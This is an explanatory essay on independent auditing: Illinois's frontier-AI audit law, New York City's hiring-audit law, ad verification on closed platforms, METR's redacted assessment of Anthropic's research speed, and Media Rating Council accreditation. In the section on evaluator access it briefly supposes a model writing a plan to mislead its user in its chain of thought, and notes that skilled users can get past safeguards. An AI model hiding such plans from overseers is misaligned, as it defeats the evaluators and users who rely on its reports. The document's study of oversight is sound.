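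Investors lose money when a scandal lowers a company's share price, so they should want accurate findings about anything likely to cause one. But they also profit when a model launches early. An investor who can sell quickly may care more about whether an audit reassures other investors than about whether the model is safe.

### The Illinois audit clause

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois audit bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. A developer that expects to buy audits anyway may prefer that its competitors have to buy them too.

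The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The engrossed version, an earlier official text of the bill, has the same audit clause and fines as the enacted law.

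| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The auditor must have shown it can do the work, including by employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | There is no licence or register of auditors |
| Ownership | Neither company may have a financial interest in the other | The Act does not define "financial interest" |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not on terms that depend on the results | The developer picks the auditor and can pick another next year |
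| Access | The auditor sees all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer may restrict notes and copying, or require the auditor to work on its premises |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | The developer makes the redactions |
| Fines | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | The fines apply to the developer, not the auditor |

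The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It names the people who did the audit, explains their methods and the information they reviewed, lists their conflicts of interest, and is signed by a lead auditor.

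These requirements would make it harder to sell an empty certificate. A reader could at least tell whether the auditor interviewed staff or only read documents, unless the developer redacts that part.

The audit is fairly narrow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, but the audit clause refers only to one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them.

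The developer also writes the framework it is audited against. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit checks whether the developer kept its published commitments, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Some existing commitments are too vague to break, such as a promise that the company "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could, however, verify a promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, the Act gives it some incentive to promise less.

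The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine. Developers already publish similar frameworks under California law, which should help. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit beforehand, so they can fix problems before anyone has to publish the results.

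The ban on financial interests would stop a developer from owning its auditor and an audit firm from holding the developer's shares. It is less clear whether the ban would stop an individual auditor from owning some. The Act requires the report to disclose the conflicts of everyone who worked on the audit, which suggests that it allows some personal conflicts. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers and that the Act forbids these. The second claim seems too strong, because the Act forbids a financial interest and an unpaid research partnership may not be one.

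The ban on payment by results leaves the leniency model's main incentive in place, because an auditor who delivers bad news can still lose next year's contract. The Act has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment or repeat readings. It even lacks the limit that Gujarat's old system put on how many years an auditor could keep the same client.

Redaction could hide much of what the auditor finds. The developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may apply the same redactions if they ask to see the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model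 is in use plus five years, so a court might eventually obtain it.

A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers. A large developer could probably afford to skip the audit and pay the fine, though doing so openly would be embarrassing and the next fine could be as much as $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, not people harmed by a model.

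Several technology trade groups opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. The NYU centre thinks the wait until 2028 answers this objection, and that the legal duty will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. That is plausible, since few companies would train auditors for customers who might never come. But a deadline guarantees only that developers will need signed reports by then, and if good auditors are still scarce, bad ones will get the work.

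Federal action could affect state audit requirements. President Trump has ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the White House had given no sign of suing any state by June. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if Illinois officials find that the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

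### What other laws require

California and New York came close to requiring audits as well. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the audit industry time to grow. The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require audits. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

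New York's original RAISE Act required an annual audit, but the legislature removed that requirement in the 2026 amendments, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The NYU centre blames the removal on months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same disclosure rules as California's law and the same maximum fines as Illinois's.

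The European Union has gone furthest on testing the models themselves. Developers can sign the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act to show that they comply with the law. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate those models, a requirement that stayed in the code despite earlier talk of removing it.

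*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exemptions from the outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that would rather not be evaluated has little reason to help end the shortage. Signing the code is also voluntary, so a developer can show compliance with the AI Act some other way.

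An Illinois auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. A European evaluator could find a dangerous ability in a model even though its developer had followed every procedure. A developer that sells in both places may need both checks, and neither would replace the other.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is an early test of whether a legal duty creates real demand for AI audits. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use it.

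In the central calculation, the auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the share for the group it selects most often. If the software picks 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page on a site about AI audits.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

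Those percentages don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer that publishes nothing may be ignoring its duty, or may have concluded that it has none. If all 391 employers used software that the law covers, fewer than 5% published an audit. If only 40 of them did, and those included the 18, the figure would be 45%. Outsiders, including job applicants, can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Consumer Reports, which took part in the research, concluded that the law was falling short of its goals.

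The state comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a review published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where city officials had found only one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

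This second result matters more for the design of audit laws because it does not depend on guessing which employers the law covers. The officials looked at the same companies as the comptroller's staff but missed nearly all of the 17 potential violations the staff noticed. Some of the companies may have had a good defence, however.

The fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so even at the lowest rate a violation that lasted a year would cost $182,500. But if officials catch one in 17 violations at the companies they review, the expected fine at those companies falls to about $11,000, and it is lower still for a company that might not be reviewed. Many employers could reasonably have decided that an audit was not worth the trouble.

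The law did create some business for auditors. *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that three firms produced more than half of the published audits, with Holistic AI and DCI Consulting at about 20% each and BABL AI at about 16%. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve enforcement. If it does, these firms should get more customers without having to improve their audits.

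Illinois should find it easier to notice a missing audit, because only a few companies are large enough to qualify and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. The New York officials' other failure, overlooking most of the apparent problems at the companies they checked, would be easier to repeat. An Illinois official with a heavily redacted report on a frontier developer would have a harder job than the New York officials did.

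## Checking a closed system with data its owner supplies

A verification firm cannot put its own tag on a YouTube ad. It works from records that Google supplies, so it can classify every record correctly and still report wrong results if the records are wrong. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they rely on a developer's internal data. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

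### What a verification firm receives

Outside firms cannot use tracking pixels (tiny images or bits of code that report when an ad loads) on YouTube, according to Google's help page *YouTube campaigns*. An advertiser that wants an outside check picks an approved company and enters an ID from that company in its Google account. Google's *Third-party measurement on YouTube* lists 14 approved companies, including DoubleVerify, IAS, Zefr and Nielsen.

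Google then sends the company a feed of data about the campaign's ads. The company applies its rules to the data and gives the advertiser a score, such as the share of ads that were viewable. Meta also admits only approved firms, and Zefr describes viewability checks on TikTok and other closed platforms similarly, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, a trade newsletter.

A firm can use such a feed to check whether the platform applied the agreed definition of a viewable ad, but not whether each ad was really on screen. Suppose a campaign shows 1,000 video ads, and 900 of them stay on screen for the required two seconds. Because of a fault, the platform's app records another 50 as on screen for two seconds when the user had already scrolled past. The feed will contain 950 viewable ads, so the platform and the firm will both report 95%, when the true figure is 90%. Their agreement doesn't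 show that the figure is accurate, because both used the same faulty records.

Joshua Koran, an ad technology expert and a critic of the large platforms, told Digiday that outside firms need event-level data, a separate record for each ad, to check what a platform tells them. With that data, the firms would catch some errors, such as totals that don't add up, but they might miss the 50 false records, which could look like any others.

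Suitability is easier to check, since anyone can watch a public YouTube video and disagree with its rating. But the verification firm still depends on Google to tell it which videos the ads accompanied. In *New MRC accreditations and partners for Google and YouTube ads measurement*, Pahlavan (2018), a Google executive, reported a 99% success rate on brand safety in tests with DoubleVerify and IAS but did not define success. If it meant that 99% of ads ran with acceptable videos, a million ads in a campaign of 100 million could still have run with unacceptable videos.

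A verification firm could test a feed by planting known events in it. It could ask people to watch YouTube on their own phones, record which ads appeared, and look for those ads in Google's data. If the feed left out 5% of ads at random, the chance that 60 planted views would all turn up would be only about 5% (0.95⁶⁰). Google would have to supply event-level data, and the test would fail if Google could recognise the testers' accounts.

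Outsiders can gather more evidence about a platform's ads when those ads run on other companies' sites. In 2023 Adalytics reported that ads bought through YouTube were appearing on other companies' websites and apps, often muted or playing automatically. According to Digiday, Google answered that DoubleVerify and IAS could verify those ads through Ads Data Hub, a Google service that lets outside companies query Google's records but not export individual records. Neumann points out in *How The YouTube Scandal Exposes A Double Measurement Failure* that attempts to measure the problem gave conflicting results.

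### Facebook's video errors

Some advertisers objected to closed platforms before Facebook's errors became known. Tubefilter's *Brands Won’t Buy YouTube, Facebook Ads Without Better Viewability Testing* (2015) reports that in May 2015 several were refusing to buy from publishers that barred outside tracking, as YouTube and Facebook both did.

In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for about two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the viewing time from all views by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds. Suppose 400 people watch a video for one second and 600 watch it for 10 seconds. The 1,000 viewers watch for 6,400 seconds in total, an average of 6.4 seconds each. Facebook's method would divide 6,400 by 600 to give 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high. Facebook told the agency group Publicis that the real error was probably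 between 60% and 80%.

More errors followed. Digiday's *Third-party measurement is no magic bullet* reports that advertisers were not much concerned by the first one, but by the third they had begun to doubt Facebook's numbers in general. Procter & Gamble, one of the world's largest advertisers, threatened to stop buying from any platform that did not have accredited outside viewability measurement by the end of 2017. AdExchanger's *Where The Walled Gardens Are* reported that 89% of members surveyed by the Association of National Advertisers wanted the Media Rating Council to audit the big platforms. Facebook and YouTube agreed to audits. The errors seem to have given advertisers the leverage to get audits they already wanted.

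An outside firm could have caught the 2016 error by recalculating the average from a record of every view, including the short ones. If Facebook had supplied only the finished average, the firm would have passed on the same wrong number.

### Whether to pay for a platform's own numbers

Around December 2025, Zefr began arguing that advertisers should not pay for viewability checks on closed platforms. Its chief executive, Rich Raddon, told Digiday that the platforms give verification firms the viewability data for free, and that the firms apply some logic to it and mostly charge as much as they do on the open web, where they take the measurements themselves. Raddon thought advertisers could have spent tens of millions of dollars on these checks, and said Zefr would provide viewability figures for free, starting with TikTok.

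The estimate is plausible for the industry as a whole. At DoubleVerify's average fee of about seven cents per thousand ads, $30 million would pay for checks on about 430 billion ads. That is less than 5% of the ads DoubleVerify alone measured in 2025, although many of those ran on the open web and the company's fees cover more than viewability.

Zefr stands to gain from this argument. Its main business is suitability, so giving away viewability figures probably costs it little and puts pressure on DoubleVerify and IAS. Neither company commented in time for Digiday's article. Many of the other people Digiday approached said the programmes were still valuable and independent. Most of them were anonymous because they deal with the platforms.

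They are partly right, because a verification firm can report figures from YouTube, TikTok and ordinary websites together, using the same definitions. This saves the advertiser work and could reveal a platform that counts more generously than the rest. That may be worth a fee, but a smaller one than a real measurement. Zefr's free figures would be no more independent if they came from the same feeds. The quality of those feeds now matters more on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta has withdrawn from the Media Rating Council's brand-safety audits and relies on outside firms instead.

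### Ads in a private conversation

OpenAI also has to persuade advertisers to trust its figures. Before the company announced its October 2026 pilot with DoubleVerify and IAS, its head of advertising, David Dugan, called outside measurement "a natural step" in an interview for Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*. ChatGPT advertisers then received data on bids and results but no proof that a real person had seen an ad. OpenAI had been selling ads for only about four months, so it was considering outside checks much earlier in its ad business than Facebook had.

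A chat is harder to check than a video because it is private, and OpenAI refuses to share chat contents with advertisers. Claire Holubowskyj, an analyst at Enders Analysis, told Digiday that this refusal makes outside verification a requirement. But to judge whether a whisky ad was suitable, a verification firm needs to know whether the user was asking about cocktails or about giving up drinking. If OpenAI supplied only a label such as "food and drink", the firm could not tell whether the label was right.

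OpenAI could instead run the verification firm's classifier on its own computers and release only the ratings. The chats would stay private and the firm's classifier would still determine the ratings, but the firm would have to trust OpenAI to give the classifier the right chats.

### What each kind of access to AI can show

AI evaluators can sometimes get much closer to a system than verification firms get to YouTube. Different kinds of access support different claims.

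| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | That the released model can do something dangerous | What it could do without safeguards, and what unreleased models can do |
| Deeper model access | What the model can do with fewer safeguards, and how it reasons | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Internal records | Whether the company's public claims match its own data | Whether the records are complete and staff follow the written procedures |
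| Staff interviews | How people say they work, and why the records look as they do | Whether the staff are right |

If an evaluator with only public access fails to get a dangerous answer, that is weak evidence that the model can't give one, because a more skilled user might get past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, suggests that evaluators may need a version with limited safety training to find out what the model is capable of. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need a version with them switched on.

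To repeat a developer's own test, an evaluator needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum concedes that these are often hard to get. Even with all three, the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR fairly deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An evaluator who sees only the final answer could miss a plan to mislead the user that the model wrote in its chain of thought.

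The project's terms were weaker than the access METR received, because any company could leave without METR telling the public, until that company approved the use of its private information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. There is no sign that any of them left, but a reader would not know if a fifth company had taken part, disliked its results and withdrawn.

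An evaluator with internal records can check a company's argument as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the risk from AI that automates research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that revealed little about the overall risk because of its size and wording. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe how a safeguard should work but may not show how it performs under stress.

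Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party should survey and interview a developer's staff and managers directly. Employees might be franker with an outsider than with their employer, but they can still be sincerely wrong about how productive they are.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

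For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and test scores for released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people did the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

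METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received that access, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. In this respect METR was in the same position as a firm that checks YouTube ads. It could analyse Anthropic's test scores in any way it liked but could not rerun the tests on the newest models.

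Most of the team concluded that, on tasks where it is clear what counts as success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
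| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The first would matter a good deal. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. Correcting the earlier rate to 13.5 points would lower the ratio to 1.4 without any change in the recent rate.

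METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

The interviews and surveys show why an evaluator needs more than one kind of evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

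Access to private records also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up well below two.

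In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have drawn that conclusion with much confidence from the public report.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing material includes METR's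 analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but not how hard it looked or what it ruled out.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These removals mattered much more than some earlier ones. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the removed material had no effect on its conclusions.

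Anthropic does not seem to have used its right to suppress bad news, since METR published its criticism of the August report. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Another team could reach a different view from the same evidence.

### Reasons for secrecy and ways around it

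According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Although a company has an interest in calling its secrets dangerous, the argument has some force, because a method that speeds up AI research would also speed up the risks METR was assessing.

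The same conflict arose over Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model whose abilities jumped sharply. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence was also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

Security is another reason to limit evaluators' access. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses. If a developer sent its model files or training data to five evaluators, there would be five more places they could be stolen from.

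Some information is dangerous no matter who owns it. For example, a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail would help people who want to defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only "the minimum information necessary" and protecting model files and training data. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and evaluators cannot ask for a record they don't know exists.

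Most of these worries are stronger reasons to limit what an evaluator publishes or takes away than to limit what it sees. On-site review, which the Illinois law lets developers insist on, is one way to limit the first without limiting the second. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic gave the six team members company computers and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

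An evaluator on site can look around and ask follow-up questions, which a firm that receives a fixed data feed cannot do. The sensitive files can also stay where they are. However, Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the companies they assess, and an on-site team that uses the company's computers and desks can lose its access within hours.

On-site review does little for readers, who still see only what the developer lets the evaluator publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of AI risk is too young for evaluators to only verify claims, because companies' claims are not standardised and there are no settled methods for testing them. Developing those methods requires many people to examine the evidence and argue about it.

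How much secrecy is tolerable therefore depends on the question. Readers can accept a trusted auditor's yes or no on whether a company ran a promised test before releasing a model. They need to see much more of the evidence on a question such as whether AI research will keep accelerating, because experts with the same data disagree about the answer.

A second team with the same access could help where publication is impossible. If it worked independently of METR and also arrived at a figure near two, readers would have more reason to believe the estimate, although the same incomplete records could still mislead both teams. Mowshowitz favours having Congress subpoena the full report. Anthropic could also agree to publish the removed evidence after a fixed delay. Trade secrets lose value as methods change, and they should lose it sooner if progress really has doubled, but evidence published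 a year late would come too late to affect decisions about the next few models.

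## Accreditation and who checks the checkers

An advertiser that cannot test DoubleVerify's work can at least check whether the Media Rating Council (MRC) has accredited it. The MRC sends accountants to audit measurement companies every year, and its members then vote on whether each product meets its standards. Accreditation covers only particular measurements in particular places, so a firm can truthfully call itself accredited and still sell much that no MRC auditor has examined. Companies that evaluate AI models have no comparable accrediting body. The British government considered accreditation for AI assurance firms in 2025 and decided that the market was not ready.

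### How the MRC reaches a decision

The MRC exists because Congress chose not to regulate audience ratings. In 1963 and 1964, a committee led by Representative Oren Harris held hearings on whether television and radio ratings were accurate. *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009) quotes the committee's conclusion that a law would burden the government and probably accomplish no more than the industry could. The industry had meanwhile set up the body that became the MRC. Ivie was the MRC's chief executive, and he gave this testimony to defend its procedures before a later committee.

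The Media Rating Council's members are companies that buy, sell or place advertising, such as television networks, publishers, agencies and advertisers. In 2009 most of them paid $12,500 a year. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* puts the board at about 170 seats, one for each membership, and a company can hold more than one membership. Companies that only supply measurements, such as Nielsen, cannot join, but the rule does not exclude platforms that both sell and measure ads.

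The MRC hires the accountants, and the company under audit pays for them. According to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*, an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which favours large firms over small ones. Ivie testified that the MRC keeps none of this money and is funded by its members' dues.

This arrangement removes an auditor's incentive to please the company it audits, because an accounting firm that wants more MRC work has to satisfy the MRC. The Illinois AI law leaves that incentive in place, since a frontier developer will choose its own auditor and can choose another the next year. The Gujarat experiment went further than the MRC by assigning auditors at random and checking a sample of their readings.

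The accountants' report can run to 400 pages. A committee of members with an interest in that kind of measurement reads it, discusses it with the accountants and the MRC's staff, and votes on a recommendation. The executive director adds an assessment and passes the recommendation to a larger committee and then to the full board, which has the final vote.

A member with a vested interest can join the discussion but not vote. However, the MRC's code of conduct defines conflicts of interest fairly narrowly. Sharing an owner with the audited company or suing it counts as a conflict, but being its customer does not, so a television network can vote on the service that counts its viewers. Customers know the product well, but they gain or lose money depending on what it reports. The main protection is that buyers and sellers both vote, since buyers lose from inflated counts and sellers lose from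 low ones.

Outsiders learn little about the reasons for an accreditation decision. The audit report stays confidential unless the MRC, the accountants and the audited company all agree to release it, and the MRC does not reveal how individual members voted. Members can read the full report, a benefit the Media Rating Council advertises in *Benefits of Membership*. An advertiser that pays its dues can learn where DoubleVerify's methods are weak, while a researcher or small advertiser outside the MRC has to rely on the accreditation letter and whatever DoubleVerify discloses.

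### What DoubleVerify's letter approves

The letter that the Media Rating Council (2026) sent DoubleVerify on 13 April mostly lists individual metrics, formats and languages. The table covers DoubleVerify's main reporting products.

| Where the ad ran | What the approval covers | Invalid traffic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and mobile apps | Impressions, viewability, attention measures, and ratings of the page or app | General and sophisticated |
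| Connected TV | Impressions, video viewability on certified apps, and ratings of the app | General and sophisticated |
| TikTok's mobile app | Impressions and viewability of video ads | General and sophisticated |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds | Reporting of impressions and viewability that Meta measured | General only |
| YouTube in-stream and bumper ads | Reporting of impressions and viewability that Google measured | General only |

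Every other placement on Facebook and Instagram is outside the approval. So are YouTube Shorts, YouTube Kids and YouTube TV.

Suppose a campaign has 10 million impressions, with 4 million on websites, 2 million in the Facebook feed, 1 million in Instagram Stories and 3 million on YouTube Shorts. The approval for viewability covers the 6 million on websites and in the Facebook feed. The 4 million on websites are the only ones that DoubleVerify measured itself and filtered for disguised bots under an accredited method. An advertiser who saw one viewability figure for the whole campaign, with the MRC's logo nearby, could easily assume that the approval covered all 10 million.

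The letter is just as specific about language. DoubleVerify is approved to rate connected TV content in 10 languages. In Welsh, it is approved to rate whole websites but not individual pages.

Accreditation means that DoubleVerify's figures comply with published standards and with the procedures DoubleVerify described in its manuals and questionnaire answers. The auditors are therefore partly checking that the firm does what it says, much as an Illinois auditor will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework. But DoubleVerify must also meet standards that others wrote.

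### Ratings that leave out the pictures

DoubleVerify's approval for rating web pages covers "property-level" verification, which relies on a page's text and keywords. This approval gives no assurance about images, video or sound. Firms with this kind of approval had often described their products as "brand safety", which the MRC considers misleading.

In October 2025, *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) gave ad verification firms six months to stop using the term "brand safety" for text-based products, even in the name of a metric. After that, the MRC would not continue the accreditation of any firm that still did so. A stricter MRC standard that covers images, video and sound had existed since 2018, but few firms had volunteered for an audit against it. So for seven years, an advertiser could buy "brand safety" from an accredited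 firm even though no one had audited how that firm judged images.

DoubleVerify's letter, dated five days before the deadline, still lists "Brand Safe Ads" among the accredited metrics. DoubleVerify may have renamed it in time.

### Approvals and departures in 2026

The MRC publishes its decisions every quarter. These are some from the first half of 2026.

| Month | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
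| January | IAS | Withdrew two products from the accreditation process |
| January | Zefr | Gained approval for rating English-language in-stream videos on YouTube |
| April | HUMAN Security | Gained approval for measuring viewability |
| April | Google | Gained approval for its brand-safety controls on YouTube Shorts |
| June | IAS | Gained approval for pre-bid filters for viewability and invalid traffic |
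| June | VideoAmp | Withdrew from the accreditation process |
| June | Nielsen | Withdrew Nielsen One and suspended audits of its radio diary service |

One of the two products that IAS withdrew estimates how much attention ads receive, and the other measures ads in video games. The Media Rating Council (2026) attributed the withdrawal to IAS's "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit". That suggests the audits never took place, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that either product works badly. IAS can still sell both products.

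IAS's June approval came 15 months after Adalytics reported that ads were reaching bots despite pre-bid filters, including IAS's. The same decision renewed approval for several of IAS's older tools but excluded "ad verification", which checks the page around an ad (Media Rating Council, 2026).

VideoAmp, a rival of Nielsen in television measurement, had completed a preliminary audit in 2024, and Nielsen One, which combines television and online viewing, had reached the same stage in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether they left the process because of the cost, a change of plan or what the auditors were finding. Neither quarterly report lists a denial or suspension, but this is weak evidence of how strict the MRC is, because a company that expects to lose the vote can leave first.

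The limits of accreditation mattered in the 2023 dispute over Google Video Partners, which places YouTube ads on other companies' sites. Digiday reported that Google defended itself by citing the MRC's accreditation of its viewability and invalid-traffic tools.

In *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, Pinelli, who oversees digital standards at the MRC, explained that Google's brand safety accreditation covered only YouTube, not partner sites, and excluded live streams and YouTube Kids. No outside firm was accredited to check brand safety for Google. The viewability accreditation did include some ads on partner sites, but only certain formats in one report. Google's defence was therefore accurate for some of the disputed ads but did not address the complaint about where they ran.

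Pinelli acknowledged that the MRC needed to be more explicit about such exclusions. The MRC now publishes the accreditation letters of all accredited services, which companies could previously keep private. Zefr's approval in January also filled part of the gap on YouTube, but it doesn't cover partner sites or Shorts.

### What suspension did to Nielsen

Nielsen's case is the best test of whether losing accreditation hurts a company. In 2004 the MRC refused to accredit Nielsen's new meters for measuring local television audiences. PPC Land reports that Nielsen still introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer, because no law required it to wait.

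During the pandemic, Nielsen limited visits to the households whose viewing it measures, and its sample shrank. In 2021 the Media Rating Council (MRC) found that Nielsen had undercounted viewers, by an estimated 2–6% among adults aged 18 to 49. A network that sold $1 billion of advertising at a fixed price per viewer would lose about $40 million from a 4% undercount. The Video Advertising Bureau, which represents the networks' sales departments, called for the suspension of Nielsen's accreditation.

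Nielsen asked to pause accreditation of its national service. Instead, on 1 September, the MRC suspended accreditation of both its national and local television ratings. S&P Global (2021) quotes Nielsen's reply that the suspension would "not impact the usability of our data". Nielsen was largely right, since buyers and networks kept using its ratings.

The suspension did put more pressure on Nielsen to improve. The company's chief executive promised clients a 15% larger sample by the second quarter of 2023. Nielsen also agreed to add homes that watch only over the internet, which made up nearly 30% of television households in some local markets. But it had added 2,500 homes between March and the suspension, as its staff returned to work, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

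Nielsen's rivals also gained an opportunity to compete. NBCUniversal received proposals from more than 50 companies for new ways to measure its audience, and Comscore gained accreditation for television measurement in March 2024. By November 2024, Nielsen's national service had regained accreditation, and the MRC had approved its use of viewing data from streaming companies.

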